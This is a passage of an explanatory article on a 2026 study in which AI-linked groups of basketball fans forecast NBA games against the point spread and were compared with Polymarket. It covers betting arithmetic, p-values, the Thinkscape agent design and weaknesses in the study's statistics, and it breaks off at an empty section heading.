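# The 2026 Unanimous AI and Carnegie Mellon study comparing AI-connected forecasting teams with Polymarket

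## What was announced, and what do a point spread and a prediction market measure?

On 10 June 2026 the American software company Unanimous AI announced that groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans had forecast games more accurately than Polymarket, an online exchange where people trade on the outcomes of future events. The fans had about five minutes to discuss each game in Thinkscape, the company's chat platform, which divides a large group into small chat rooms and uses AI agents to carry arguments between them. In its press release, *New Study* (2026), the company put the groups' accuracy at 62% and Polymarket's at 55% across the same 50 games of the National Basketball Association (NBA), the main North American professional league. On its blog, the company also compared the effort of 25 people talking for five minutes with that of thousands of traders over 48 hours.

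Both percentages count picks "against the spread". A pick was right if the chosen team did better than the bookmakers' point spread for that game, whether or not it won. Picking against the spread is much harder than naming winners.

*Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. Three of the four authors, Louis Rosenberg, Hans Schumann and Gregg Willcox, work at Unanimous AI, where Rosenberg is chief executive and chief scientist. The fourth, Ganesh Mani, is at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the company speaks of a collaboration with Carnegie Mellon because of his affiliation. Unanimous AI sells Thinkscape to large organisations, so most of the authors had a commercial interest in the result. This is a reason to look closely at how the authors chose their comparisons, though it does not make the numbers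 wrong.

The paper appeared at HAXD 2026, the second International Conference on Human-AI Interaction and Experience Design, held in Valencia from 9 to 12 June. Ait-Mlouk (2026), writing for the organising committee in *Call for Workshop Proposals*, named the Spain Section of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, as a co-sponsor. The sponsorship was technical, the lightest kind. Under the IEEE Computer Society's *Conference Sponsorship Options*, a technical co-sponsor's members take part in the scientific programme, but the society accepts no financial or legal liability and the conference may not put "IEEE" in its title. The Spain Section is a different branch of the IEEE, so its terms may differ. Unanimous AI therefore somewhat overstated the IEEE's role when it described HAXD in April as "IEEE's" conference.

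The paper's dates follow the conference calendar. In its call for papers, *CFP*, FLICS (2026) asked for submissions by 20 February, with decisions due on 15 April and final versions on 5 May. Rosenberg submitted the first version to the preprint server arXiv on 20 February, and arXiv made it public in April. On 16 April Unanimous AI (2026) launched a forecasting feature for Thinkscape and cited the study in support of it. Rosenberg submitted a revised version on 8 May. The talk followed in June, on the 9th according to the paper's citation line and the 10th according to the press release.

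The April announcement differs from the June one in two ways. In April the company gave the 62% as a result for 56 games, whereas the paper leaves out six of the 56 forecasts as too close to count, so its total is 50. The April announcement also didn't mention Polymarket. The revised paper takes its figures on Polymarket's trading from an article about the 2026 college basketball tournaments, which began in March, after Rosenberg had submitted the first version. At least that part of the comparison must therefore have been added in the revision, when the authors already knew how the groups had done.

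### The point spread

American bookmakers take two main kinds of bet on a basketball game. The simpler is the moneyline bet, on which team wins. *Betting with a Point Spread* (Whelan, 2026), a lecture for economics students at University College Dublin, gives the example of a game between the Orlando Magic and the Washington Wizards. Orlando was the favourite at odds of -290, so a bettor had to risk $290 to win $100. Washington was at +235, so a $100 bet would win $235. With the bookmaker's margin removed, these odds correspond to a chance of about 71% for Orlando. Anyone could back the favourite in games like this one and be right about seven times in ten, so a 62% record at picking winners would be nothing special.

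The point spread removes that advantage. It is the margin by which the favourite must win for a bet on it to pay, and bookmakers set it so that a bet on either side has a roughly even chance of winning. The study used spreads from DraftKings, whose house rules describe such a bet as one on whether a team will win by more than a specific number of points, or lose by less (DraftKings, 2024).

In one game in the study, the Minnesota Timberwolves were favourites over the Portland Trail Blazers with a spread of 5.5 points, which bookmakers write as -5.5 for Minnesota and +5.5 for Portland. A bet on the favourite at this spread wins only if that team wins by six or more, as *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) explains for college games. A bet on the underdog wins if that team loses by five or fewer, or wins outright. Suppose Minnesota had won 110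 to 106. Subtracting 5.5 from Minnesota's score leaves 104.5, which is less than 106, so a bet on Portland would have won even though Portland lost the game. The half point rules out a tie against the spread. With a whole-number spread, the favourite can win by exactly that margin, and the bookmaker then returns the stakes.

*The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) describes the usual account of how bookmakers arrive at a spread like 5.5. The bookmaker publishes an opening number, then moves it as bets come in to keep the money on the two sides about equal. If too many people back the favourite at -5.5, the bookmaker moves the spread to -6 or -6.5 to make the underdog more attractive. Bookmakers also move the spread in response to news. According to Whelan, when a player is injured, American bookmakers normally change the spread and leave the odds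 alone. By the time the game starts, the spread should reflect team strength, injuries, home advantage and whatever else bettors know.

If it does, the result against the spread is close to a coin toss, so 50% is the natural baseline. A forecaster who knows only what everybody else knows will be right about half the time, the same as one who knows nothing. There is good evidence that a bettor cannot beat the spread just by always taking favourites or always taking underdogs. Whelan cites work by Tobias Moskowitz and Kaushik Vasudevan on 36,609 college and professional basketball and football games, in which spread bets lost about the same amount on average whether the team was very weak or very strong. Moneyline bets on the same games lost the most on long shots.

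A forecaster's record against the spread therefore measures whether they know, or can work out, something that bookmakers and bettors have not already accounted for. The record also depends on which spread is used, because spreads differ slightly between bookmakers and change during the day. A team that wins by six beats a spread of 5.5 but not one of 6.5. The groups in the study used the DraftKings spread at the time of their session, on the day of the game.

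### The break-even rate

Being right more than half the time is not enough to make money, because the bookmaker charges for the bet. The usual price on either side of a spread is -110: the bettor risks $110 to win $100. Let p be the share of bets that the bettor wins. On average each bet brings in $100 × p and costs $110 × (1 − p), and the bettor breaks even when the two are equal:

100p = 110(1 − p), so p = 110/210 = 0.524.

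The break-even rate is thus about 52.4%. Over 50 games, a bettor with 26 wins and 24 losses wins $2,600, loses $2,640 and ends $40 down despite a winning record. With 27 wins, the bettor would be $170 up. Someone who picks at random loses about 4.5% of the money staked in the long run, which is the bookmaker's margin.

The same arithmetic shows why professional bettors care about differences of one or two percentage points. A bettor who wins 55% of bets earns 5% on the money staked. At 62%, the return would be 18%, the figure Unanimous AI advertised in April.

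Guessing against the spread should produce a record of about 50%, but a bettor has to be right more than 52.4% of the time to profit after the bookmaker's charge. When Rosenberg and colleagues write of beating "Vegas odds", they mean doing better than 50%.

### What a prediction market's price means

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. In December 2025, Polymarket was the world's largest, according to *Battle for sports betting market heats up* (Garcia, 2025). American regulators had shut it out of the country in early 2022, but it was about to return, starting with sports. In October 2026, the NBA signed multi-year agreements with Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, according to TechSpot's *The NBA is the third major US league to partner* (2026).

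Polymarket's customers trade with one another, whereas a bookmaker takes the other side of its customers' bets. When a market on a yes-or-no question ends, a share in the correct answer pays $1 and a share in the wrong one pays nothing. According to Polymarket's documentation, the exchange creates the first shares by matching offers for Yes and No that add up to $1. If one person offers 60 cents for a Yes share and another offers 40 cents for a No share, the exchange issues one share to each and uses their combined $1 to pay the winner.

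Traders' incentives link a share's price to the probability of an event. Roughgarden explains this in *CS269I*, a set of lecture notes on incentives in computer science, using a single trader who believes that an event has probability p. A share that pays $1 if the event happens is worth p dollars on average to that trader, who should buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one. For example, a trader who gives Minnesota a 60% chance of beating the spread expects to gain 8 cents by buying a share at 52 cents. Such purchases push the price up, and sales by traders who think 52 cents is too much push it down. The price settles at a rough average of traders' beliefs, with more weight on those who stake more money, which is why people read 52 cents as a 52% chance.

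A market price only approximates a probability. Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. If the best offers are 34 cents to buy and 40 cents to sell, it shows 37, though nobody may be willing to trade at that price. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million moneyline trades on Kalshi and also documented two systematic ways sports prices depart from true probabilities.

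Prediction markets offer both kinds of basketball bet. Orrery's *Spread*, a page that reproduces Polymarket listings, shows a market on a game between the Boston Celtics and the Philadelphia 76ers with a spread of 4.5 points, in which "Celtics" shares pay if Boston wins by five or more. Among related markets on the same two teams, a moneyline market had drawn $8.2 million in trading and a spread market about $772,000. Spread markets, the kind that matters for this study, may therefore attract much less money.

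Moneyline and spread markets also produce very different prices. In a moneyline market, the favourite's shares may cost 75 cents, and if that price is accurate, the favourite will win about three times in four. In a spread market, bookmakers have already set the margin to make the sides even, so an accurate price will usually be near 50 cents. Such a price means the result could go either way, so giving the market a percentage score requires a rule for turning trading into picks. Rosenberg and colleagues counted the side that drew more contracts as the market's pick.

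### One-sided p-values

Luck can have a large effect on a record of only 50 games. The usual tool for judging how large is the p-value, which is easiest to understand with coin flips.

Suppose someone claims a talent for calling coin flips and gets 31 out of 50 right. A pure guesser would typically get 25, give or take a few. Adding up the chances that a guesser gets exactly 31 right, exactly 32, and so on up to 50 gives about 0.059, or one in seventeen. This is a one-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this good if the forecaster were no better than the stated benchmark. The example uses the study's numbers, since 62% of 50 games is 31, and 0.059 is the p-value that Rosenberg and colleagues give for the groups against a benchmark of 50%.

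The test is one-sided because it counts only surprisingly good results. A two-sided test would also count equally surprising bad results, 19 or fewer correct calls, which would double the figure to about 0.12. Researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as "statistically significant", but that threshold is a convention.

The length of the record matters as much as the percentage. Someone guessing coin flips will get 6 or more out of 10 right 38% of the time, so a 60% record over ten games is almost no evidence of skill. A guesser would get 310 or more out of 500 right, the same 62% that the groups achieved, less than once in a million attempts.

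A p-value of 0.059 does not mean there is a 5.9% chance that the groups were merely lucky. Calculating that chance would also require knowing how plausible it was, before the first game, that fans in a five-minute chat could beat the bookmakers. The less plausible that was, the more likely it is that luck explains the 31 correct picks. The p-value also depends on the benchmark. It is higher against 52.4% or 55% than against 50%, because the same record is less surprising.

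### Two gaps of seven points

Unanimous AI used the figure of seven points for two different comparisons in the June announcement. In the headline of the newswire version, the company wrote that its teams had outperformed prediction markets "by 7 Points", which is the gap between the groups' 62% and Polymarket's 55%. The company also wrote that sustained accuracy above 55% against the spread is "world-class", that only a handful of professional bettors reach this level in a year, and that the groups had exceeded the threshold by seven percentage points. The two gaps are the same size only because Polymarket's score happened to round to 55%.

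Both figures in the Polymarket comparison come from the same 50 games, so a difference of seven percentage points is three or four games. The comparison with professionals sets a result from 50 games against a rate that bettors have to keep up over a far longer record, as the word "sustained" implies. A bettor whose true rate is 55% will get 31 or more games right in about one of every five 50-game runs.

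## How do AI agents join thirty people into one conversation?

Live conversation works best in small groups. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights*, put the useful range at four to seven people. In larger groups, each person gets less time to speak, turn-taking becomes disorderly and each comment draws fewer replies. They cite research by Fay, Garrod and Carletta on how discussion turns from dialogue into a series of monologues as a group approaches ten members, and research by Hackman and Vidmar suggesting that people are most satisfied in groups of about five. Unanimous AI's product page, *Hyperchat AI*, puts the breakdown above 7 to 10 people, but the company's patent puts it above 12 to 15. All of these figures are far below the 25 to 30 fans in the NBA study.

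Speech limits the size of a conversation because only one person can talk at a time. In five minutes, 27 people would get 11 seconds each. The fans in the study typed instead, which any number of people can do at once, but the limit then becomes how much each person can read. Rosenberg and colleagues measured between 38 and 56 characters per minute per participant, depending on the game. At 45 characters, 27 people in a single chat room would produce about 200 words a minute, and each of them would have to read nearly all of it while writing replies. A subgroup of five would produce fewer than 40 words a minute.

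Dividing people up seems to get them to write more. In an earlier test, people in groups of 48 contributed 51% more content on Thinkscape than in one shared chat room, and the gap between the most and least talkative people was 37% smaller (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024, *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*). Neither figure measures the quality of what they wrote.

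When people are split into separate chat rooms, an argument made in one room stays there. If one fan knows that a Minnesota starter is playing with an injury, only three or four other people find out. Most people can't follow the conversations in two rooms at once, so Unanimous AI puts an AI agent in each room, and the agents pass arguments between rooms.

### From magnets to chat rooms

Swarm AI, the company's first method for joining people into a group, used a shared on-screen puck instead of conversation. Carnegie Mellon University dates it to 2014. Participants all saw the same question and a set of possible answers. In *Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg (2025) describes how each participant used a graphical magnet to pull the puck towards an answer. Everyone pulled at the same time and adjusted as the puck moved, while algorithms estimated each person's conviction from how they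 handled the magnet. The method was modelled on honeybee swarms, whose scouts "dance" for rival nest sites until one site wins enough support.

A tug-of-war of this kind needs a fixed list of answers, and it produces a decision without any reasons. To get reasons, Unanimous AI needed people to talk. Spreading that talk through a large group required software that could summarise a chat and restate the summary as a chat message, which large language models made practical. The company filed a provisional patent application on 4 March 2023. The resulting patent, *Methods and systems for hyperchat conversations among large networked populations*, describes a basic loop in which a server sends chunks of each subgroup's chat to a language model, gets back a summary and posts it in another subgroup's chat. The patent gives GPT-3 and ChatGPT as examples of suitable models. The company first called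 the method Conversational Swarm Intelligence and now sells it as Hyperchat AI.

For this version, the company changed its biological model from bees to fish. A fish in a school reacts only to its nearest neighbours, but the neighbourhoods overlap, so a turn at one edge spreads quickly to the other. The AI agents are meant to provide the overlap that human conversations lack. The comparison explains the design but is not evidence that the design makes people better at forecasting basketball.

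The rule for choosing what to pass on has changed considerably since then. In the 2023 system, an agent passed a summary of one subgroup's discussion to a neighbouring subgroup. By the time of an IQ-test study in January 2024, an agent could send content to any subgroup. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards Collective Superintelligence* that the agents shared content according to the confidence and conviction behind it. By 2025 the company had almost reversed the emphasis, favouring content that would challenge the people receiving it. The company's earliest tests therefore used a noticeably different system from the one in the NBA study, though the platform had the same name.

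### How an argument travels

Each session in the NBA study began with a 30-second video about the system. The software then divided participants at random into five or six subgroups, each with four or five people and one surrogate agent. A human moderator posted the two teams and the current spread, and asked which team was more likely to beat the spread and why. Participants had instructions to give reasons and to say when they agreed or disagreed with one another. A timer on each screen counted down from five minutes.

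During those five minutes, each surrogate agent repeatedly monitored its subgroup's chat, picked out the main insights, sent them to the agents in other subgroups, and posted the insights it received as ordinary chat messages. Rosenberg and colleagues define an "insight" as a forecast together with one or more reasons for or against it and an estimate of how strongly people held it. An invented example for the Minnesota game is the forecast "Portland will stay within 5.5 points", the reason "Minnesota played last night and will be tired", and an estimate of fairly high conviction.

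A central program, the Deliberative Matching Engine, controls where each insight goes. For every subgroup, it keeps a list of the insights that members have raised or an agent has brought in, and a running estimate of which way the subgroup is leaning. To choose the next message for a subgroup, the program excludes the insights already on its list and selects the remaining one that is likely to challenge the subgroup's current view the most.

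Suppose the members of one subgroup agree that Minnesota will cover the spread, and have already discussed Minnesota's defence and Portland's poor shooting. A second subgroup has raised the point about tired players, and a third has a new argument for Minnesota. The matching engine would send the first subgroup the point about tired players, because it is new to them and counts against their view. The third subgroup's argument is also new to them, but it would only confirm what they already believe.

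The company prefers disagreement because a good counterargument may change people's minds and because it helps show how sure they are. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* that people who simply agree with each other reveal very little about their certainty. Someone who meets a strong objection has to defend, weaken or give up their view, and the software uses that reaction to estimate conviction.

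Under this rule, if five of six subgroups favour Minnesota, all five will tend to receive arguments for Portland, and most of those arguments may come from the few people who back Portland. Their reasons then get far more exposure than they would in an ordinary discussion. This is useful when the minority knows something the majority doesn't, but it also keeps giving the majority reasons to doubt itself when the majority is right.

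*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a chat system in which a language model plays devil's advocate. After about eight human messages, it posts a counterargument to the emerging consensus, and a separate component checks that the point isn't a repeat. Thinkscape interrupts agreement in much the same way, but its objections are supposed to come from people in other subgroups.

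Rosenberg and colleagues don't explain how the matching engine measures "challenge" or say how many insights the agents passed during a typical game. The number can't have been very large, because each agent has to find its insights in what its subgroup writes. At 45 characters per minute per person, a subgroup of five writes about 190 words in five minutes.

The agents' style also matters, because people tend to treat information from an AI as more authoritative than the same information from a person. Rosenberg acknowledges this risk and describes several precautions. The agents do not moderate, and they write in a tone similar to the human participants'. They generally label each message with the subgroup it came from, and an on-screen map shows messages moving between subgroups, to remind participants that the messages originate with other people. The agents also adjust their wording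 to convey how strongly the original subgroup felt. An argument can therefore sound confident or hesitant depending on the software's estimate of conviction, so an inaccurate estimate could affect the discussion well before the final count.

### What participants see of the group's opinion

Participants also saw a live graph of how much support each answer had, with a dotted line at the average. Forecasters who see what others think may follow the crowd and stop contributing what they know. Rosenberg cites an experiment in which researchers gave a first upvote to randomly chosen comments on an online forum. That vote raised the likelihood of later positive ratings by 32% and shifted the final ratings by 25%.

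To limit this kind of herding, Thinkscape expands its graph of support in stages. Early in the discussion, the graph shows people only the support within their own subgroup. It then adds one or two other subgroups, and finally covers everyone. This is meant to let people form and defend their views within their subgroup before they learn where the whole group stands.

Dividing people into subgroups should help for the same reason. A forceful person can directly dominate only three or four others, and five or six opening comments compete for influence, where a single chat room would have one. A forceful person's argument can spread further only if an agent passes it on, and it then has to persuade people who never met that person.

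These measures delay herding more than they prevent it. The forecast depends on people's positions at the end of the discussion, when the graph shows them the whole group's leaning. Rosenberg and colleagues do not report when the graph widened to the whole group, or whether people moved towards the average after seeing it. The graph may also help correct mistakes. A fan who thinks the dotted line is too close to Minnesota can say so, which the authors present as one of the graph's purposes.

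### Turning chat into a score

At the end of the five minutes nobody votes. Instead, a language model analyses what each person has written and estimates which of four answers they support:

- risk 20 points on Team A;
- risk 10 points on Team A;
- risk 10 points on Team B;
- risk 20 points on Team B.

The points are imaginary and measure confidence. They also keep the discussion going when most people already agree on the team, because the group still has to argue about how much to risk.

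For each participant, the software divides 100% of support among the four answers. If someone says Minnesota will win easily and gives good reasons, it assigns a high share to risking 20 points on Minnesota, while for someone who picks Minnesota without much conviction, it assigns more to risking 10. The estimate also depends on how people respond to counterarguments and how their views shift. The software updates these scores throughout the discussion, so it can also use them for the graph.

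Each estimate is based on little evidence. At the conversation rates in the study, the average participant typed between 190 and 280 characters per game, or roughly 30 to 45 words. In a later baseball study on the same platform, *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) counted 0.66 messages per person per minute. At that rate, a person would send about three messages in a discussion of four and a half minutes. Three short messages can easily show which team a person prefers, but they provide much less evidence of how that person reacts when challenged, or whether blunt wording reflects real certainty or just a writing style.

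The software then averages support across all participants and combines the four averages into a single number, the Weighted Collective Forecast (WCF). With A20 standing for the share of support for risking 20 points on Team A, and so on, the formula is:

WCF = (−2 × A20) + (−1 × A10) + (1 × B10) + (2 × B20)

The result lies between −2 and +2. A negative score is a pick for Team A and a positive one is a pick for Team B, unless the score is very close to zero. Here is an invented example with Minnesota as Team A and Portland as Team B:

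| Answer | Value | Share of support | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, risk 20 | −2 | 25% | −0.50 |
| Minnesota, risk 10 | −1 | 20% | −0.20 |
| Portland, risk 10 | +1 | 50% | +0.50 |
| Portland, risk 20 | +2 | 5% | +0.10 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **−0.10** |

The group's pick is Minnesota, although 55% of the support is for Portland, because most of Portland's support is lukewarm and support at 20 points counts twice as much as support at 10. At the extreme, a team can become the pick with just over 36% of the support, if all of its support is at 20 points and all of the other team's is at 10.

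Under the formula, the score depends on both how much support each team has and how many points people want to risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a score of −2 as 100% support for Team A and zero as 50% support for each team, which is only partly right. If everyone wanted to risk 10 points on Team A, it would have 100% support but the score would be −1. A score of zero can also mean that one third of the support is for risking 20 points on one team and two thirds is for risking 10 on the other.

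Counting confident people more heavily makes sense only if the people who sound sure know more. A fan who has followed both teams all season should be surer than one who is guessing, and a simple majority vote would treat them as equals. Splitting people into subgroups is supposed to limit a forceful person's influence by giving them fewer people to influence directly, but the scoring gives up to twice as much weight to someone who writes with certainty. The authors don't compare the weighted score with a plain majority of the same participants, or report whether scores far from zero were right more often than scores close to it.

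Weighting by inferred feeling goes back to the start of the conversational method. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023), 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar, and the group's answer was the average of their estimates, weighted by the sentiment in their messages. The 2026 baseball study uses the same −2 to +2 scale as the NBA study, with margins of victory in place of points at risk.

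The Weighted Collective Forecast measures support, and the paper gives no method for converting it into a probability. Unlike a Polymarket price, a score of −0.10 does not correspond to any particular chance of beating the spread. Unanimous AI wrote in April that the system produced a "probabilistic forecast" for each game, but the paper contains no such forecasts.

### The toss-up rule

When the score fell between −0.08 and +0.08, Rosenberg and colleagues classed the game as a toss-up and recorded no pick. This is reasonable because a score of 0.01 in either direction is almost no evidence of what the group believes. In the example above, −0.10 lies just outside the band, so it counts as a full pick for Minnesota, just as −1.5 would.

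The band is so narrow that one person can change the result. In a group of 27, a participant who switches from risking 10 points on Minnesota to risking 10 on Portland moves the score by 2/27, or about 0.07, which is enough to turn the −0.10 in the example into a toss-up. Switching from 20 points on one team to 20 on the other moves it by 0.15, almost the full width of the band. If the language model gets one person's position wrong, the score moves as much as it would if that person had really changed their mind.

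The authors call the band a small margin of noise, but they do not report measuring the noise. They could have scored the same transcripts several times and checked how much the results varied. They also do not explain why they chose 0.08 or say whether they chose it before they knew the results of the games. The timing matters because a slightly wider or narrower band would have changed which games counted.

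### What the software controls

Rosenberg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that surrogate agents introduce neither new facts nor AI-generated opinions, and Unanimous AI repeated the point about new information when it announced the NBA result in April 2026. The company also has co-agents, which bring outside information into a discussion, but each subgroup in the NBA study had only a surrogate. If the system worked as described, the groups' knowledge of basketball came from the fans. The NBA study doesn't report whether participants could look up injuries or statistics during the session.

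The software still strongly influences the outcome. The fans supply the arguments, but the matching engine selects which ones each subgroup reads, and the surrogate agents reword them. An agent can introduce errors even when it consults no outside source, for example if a fan writes that a player "might sit out" and the agent tells another subgroup that he is out. Rosenberg wrote in 2025 that the company's platforms let users audit what the agents pass on, but the NBA paper includes no such audit.

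In a blog post about the study, Unanimous AI said the system lets the arguments with the strongest "deliberative merit" drive the group's decision. The software cannot determine which argument is correct before a game is played. It can only track how people respond, so merit here is close to persuasiveness. A vivid story about a team's winning streak may persuade more people than a dull statistic that predicts the result better.

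The language model's estimates of what people believe are the least documented part of the system. Rosenberg and colleagues say only that "a Large Language Model" scored the NBA discussions. They don't give its instructions, explain how it scored participants who wrote nothing, or report any check of the scoring. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues disclosed more. They named GPT-3.5 as the model and explained that it scored people from −3 to +3, with zero for anyone who expressed no preference. It updated the scores after every five messages, or at most 15 seconds after a new one. They also wrote that they had validated the scores by hand and found them highly accurate, but they gave no figures. *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, a 2025 baseball study by Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, also mentions only "a Large Language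 Model".

These omissions do not affect the count of correct picks, because in every game that was not a toss-up, the system picked a team, and that team either beat the spread or did not. However, the picks may not reflect what the fans thought, since a biased or erratic scoring model could have changed the pick in close cases.

Every participant made a personal pick before each discussion. To check the scoring, the researchers could have compared those picks with the software's estimates from the first minute of chat, before many people had changed their minds. Asking everyone for a final pick after the five minutes would have tested the scoring more directly and shown how often the weighted score and a simple majority chose different teams.

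## How accurate were the groups against the bookmakers' spread?

Rosenberg and colleagues randomly selected self-described basketball fans through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. Each fan received about $6.50 for a session in which their group discussed four of that day's games. The authors mention no bonus for correct picks, so participants seem to have been paid the same regardless of how carefully they chose.

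The groups forecast 56 games over twelve weeks of the 2025–26 season, in 14 sessions of four games each. Each session had 25 to 30 people, which makes 350 to 420 places in total, and some people attended several sessions. The authors don't explain how they chose the four games on days when the NBA played more. Hindsight can't have influenced that choice, because the sessions took place before the games. The authors also don't mention a plan, written before the results came in, for analysing the forecasts. This omission matters more, because several of their comparisons depend on choices they could have made afterwards.

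### The record

Apart from the six toss-ups, the groups made 50 picks and got 31 right.

| Picks | Games | Right–wrong | Accuracy | Return | One-sided p-value against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 31–19 | 62.0% | +18.4% | 0.059 |
| Favourites | 39 | 23–16 | 59.0% | +12.6% | 0.168 |
| Underdogs | 11 | 8–3 | 72.7% | +38.8% | 0.113 |

The authors judged the overall result at the 10% level, which accepts a one-in-ten risk of a false positive, while many researchers accept only one in twenty. The p-value is very sensitive to single games, since one more correct pick would have lowered it to 0.032 and one fewer would have raised it to 0.10.

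To calculate the return, the authors imagined a bet of $100 on each pick at the usual price of -110. A correct pick then earns $90.91 and a wrong one loses $100:

- 31 correct picks × $90.91 = $2,818 won
- 19 wrong picks × $100 = $1,900 lost
- profit = $918, which is 18.4% of the $5,000 staked.

Nobody placed these bets. At a fixed price, any 31–19 record earns 18.4%, so the return adds no evidence beyond the count of correct picks. Each pick that changed from right to wrong would have reduced the profit by $191, and five would have turned it into a small loss.

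The calculation also leaves out tax. Whelan (2023) explains in *US Taxation of Gambling Winnings and Incentives to Bet* that most American gamblers take the standard deduction and so pay income tax on their winnings without subtracting their losses. For someone taxed at 22%, that raises the break-even rate from 52.4% to 58.5%. Under the 2022 rules Whelan describes, such a bettor would have kept about $298 of the $918, a return of 6%.

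The groups backed the favourite in 39 of the 50 games. Backing every favourite would have been a poor strategy that season. About two thirds of the way through, favourites had 379 wins and 429 losses against the spread (46.9%), based on adding up the team records listed by TeamRankings, a sports statistics site.

In the study's own games, favourites did a little better, beating the spread in 26 of 50 (52%). They did so in 23 of the 39 games where the groups backed them and in 3 of the 11 where the groups backed the underdog. Picking the favourite every time would therefore have produced five fewer correct picks than the groups made. That whole difference comes from the groups' underdog picks, which went 8–3. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well in 11 games about once in nine attempts.

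### What 50 games can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a record. For 31 out of 50, that range is about 48% to 74%, so the groups might be no better than chance or better than any professional bettor. The break-even rate of 52.4% and the company's "world-class" rate of 55% are both well inside the range.

The result is still uncertain when the groups are compared with the break-even rate, because the p-value rises from 0.059 to 0.11. A bettor who only breaks even in the long run would do this well in about one run out of nine. A bettor with a true win rate of 55% would do so in one out of five.

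A group that picks correctly 55% of the time is about 2.6 times as likely to get exactly 31 right as a group that guesses. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the groups were that accurate, and that otherwise they were guessing, should raise that chance to about 22% after seeing the results. Even 62% accuracy, the rate that fits the results best, is only 4.3 times as likely as guessing to produce this record. The study should make people somewhat more confident in the method, but someone who started out doubtful has good reason to remain so.

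There are also good reasons to doubt a rate as high as 62% from the start. In *A statistical theory of optimal decision-making in sports betting*, Dmochowski (2023) proves a limit on any forecaster's accuracy. If the likelier side of a spread bet has a 53% chance of winning, nobody can be right more than 53% of the time on such games. For the groups to have a true rate of 62%, the likelier side would need at least a 62% chance in the average game, and the groups would have to pick that side almost every time.

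A success rate against the spread can be converted into an error in points. Suppose that final margins vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 12 points, which is realistic for the NBA. A side then has a 62% chance of covering the spread when the spread is nearly four points off, and a 55% chance when it is about one and a half points off. The smaller error is plausible. In data on more than 5,000 NFL games, Dmochowski found that spreads captured 86% of the variation in the median result, and that an error of a single point was usually enough to make a bet profitable. It is much less plausible that DraftKings is typically off by four points on the day of the game and that fans can tell in which direction after five minutes of chat.

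If the groups do have some skill, their true rate is probably well below 62%. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) warn in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* that small studies often exaggerate effects. Over 50 games, a forecaster needs at least 32 correct picks, or 64%, to get a p-value below 0.05. A bettor with a true rate of 55% would reach that in only about one run out of eight, and the record would then overstate the bettor's true rate by at least nine percentage points.

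Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was limited but call it "sufficient for statistical testing". A test can be run on any number of games, but 50 are too few to reliably distinguish a very good forecaster from a lucky one. The authors describe 62% as extremely rare "over a large set of games", but their own set was small. Unanimous AI (2026) was more cautious in a set of football World Cup forecasts two days after the June announcement. It told readers that all sports predictions have a large margin of error because of chance, then cited the NBA study as a reason to trust the forecasts.

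### The six toss-ups

Leaving out the toss-ups is reasonable if the authors fixed the rule beforehand, because a bettor is free to skip a game. But the 62% covers only the games on which a group had a preference.

If the groups had leaned the wrong way in all six toss-ups, their record would be 31 out of 56 (55.4%, with a p-value of about 0.25). If they had leaned the right way in all six, it would be 37 out of 56 (66.1%, p about 0.01). Random guessing would get three of the six right on average, for a record of 34 out of 56 (60.7%, p about 0.07). The toss-ups probably make little difference, but in the worst case they would remove most of the evidence. Reporting which side of zero each of the six scores fell on would settle this.

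In April, Unanimous AI announced 62% accuracy and an 18% return for 56 games, but these percentages don't match 56 games. Getting 34 picks right would give 60.7% accuracy, and getting 35 right would give 62.5% and a 19.3% return. The company almost certainly took the percentages from the 50 scored games and mistakenly reported them for all 56. In a blog post about the study, it also wrote that every group had "easily converged" on a forecast in under five minutes, but about one forecast in nine ended without a pick by the authors' own definition.

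### How the groups compared with individual fans

The authors also compared the groups with individuals, using the personal picks that participants made before each discussion. They included the 43 people who had forecast at least 12 games, over at least three sessions. These people were right 52% of the time on average. The groups were right 62% of the time, more often than 36 of the 43 individuals (84%).

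The fact that the groups beat 84% of the participants is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of that result follows from how short the individual records are. With 12 picks, a person needs 8 correct to finish above 62%, and someone guessing has a 19% chance of doing so. That chance is 23% with 16 picks and 15% with 24. If all 43 people had flipped coins, between four and ten of them would probably have matched or beaten the groups, and seven did in the study.

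The ranking therefore can't show that the groups were better than most of their members, because a record of 62% over 50 games will beat most records made by guessing, whether the 62% came from skill or luck. The ranking also can't show that the seven people at the top were good forecasters, since chance alone would put about that many there.

The researchers also ran a bootstrap, which estimates the role of chance by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. They resampled the individual forecasts 10,000 times and compared the resulting accuracies with the groups' 62%, which gave a p-value of 0.071. This p-value is hard to check because they don't report how many forecasts each sample contained. If each contained 50 forecasts from a pool that was 52% accurate, the p-value would be about 0.10. A p-value of 0.071 would fit a pool closer to 51%.

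The bootstrap comparing the groups with individuals is nearly the same test as the one against the bookmakers, because the individuals were barely better than the 50% expected from chance. Both p-values also depend on the same 31 correct picks. If a few of those picks were lucky, they improved both results, so the two results aren't separate pieces of evidence.

Individually, the fans averaged 52% accuracy, which is close to what guessing would give, so the typical fan had almost no advantage over the bookmakers. If the groups really were much more accurate, the improvement must have come from combining what the fans knew. The average of individual records can't show whether a simple vote would have combined that knowledge just as well.

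### Leaving out the quietest discussions

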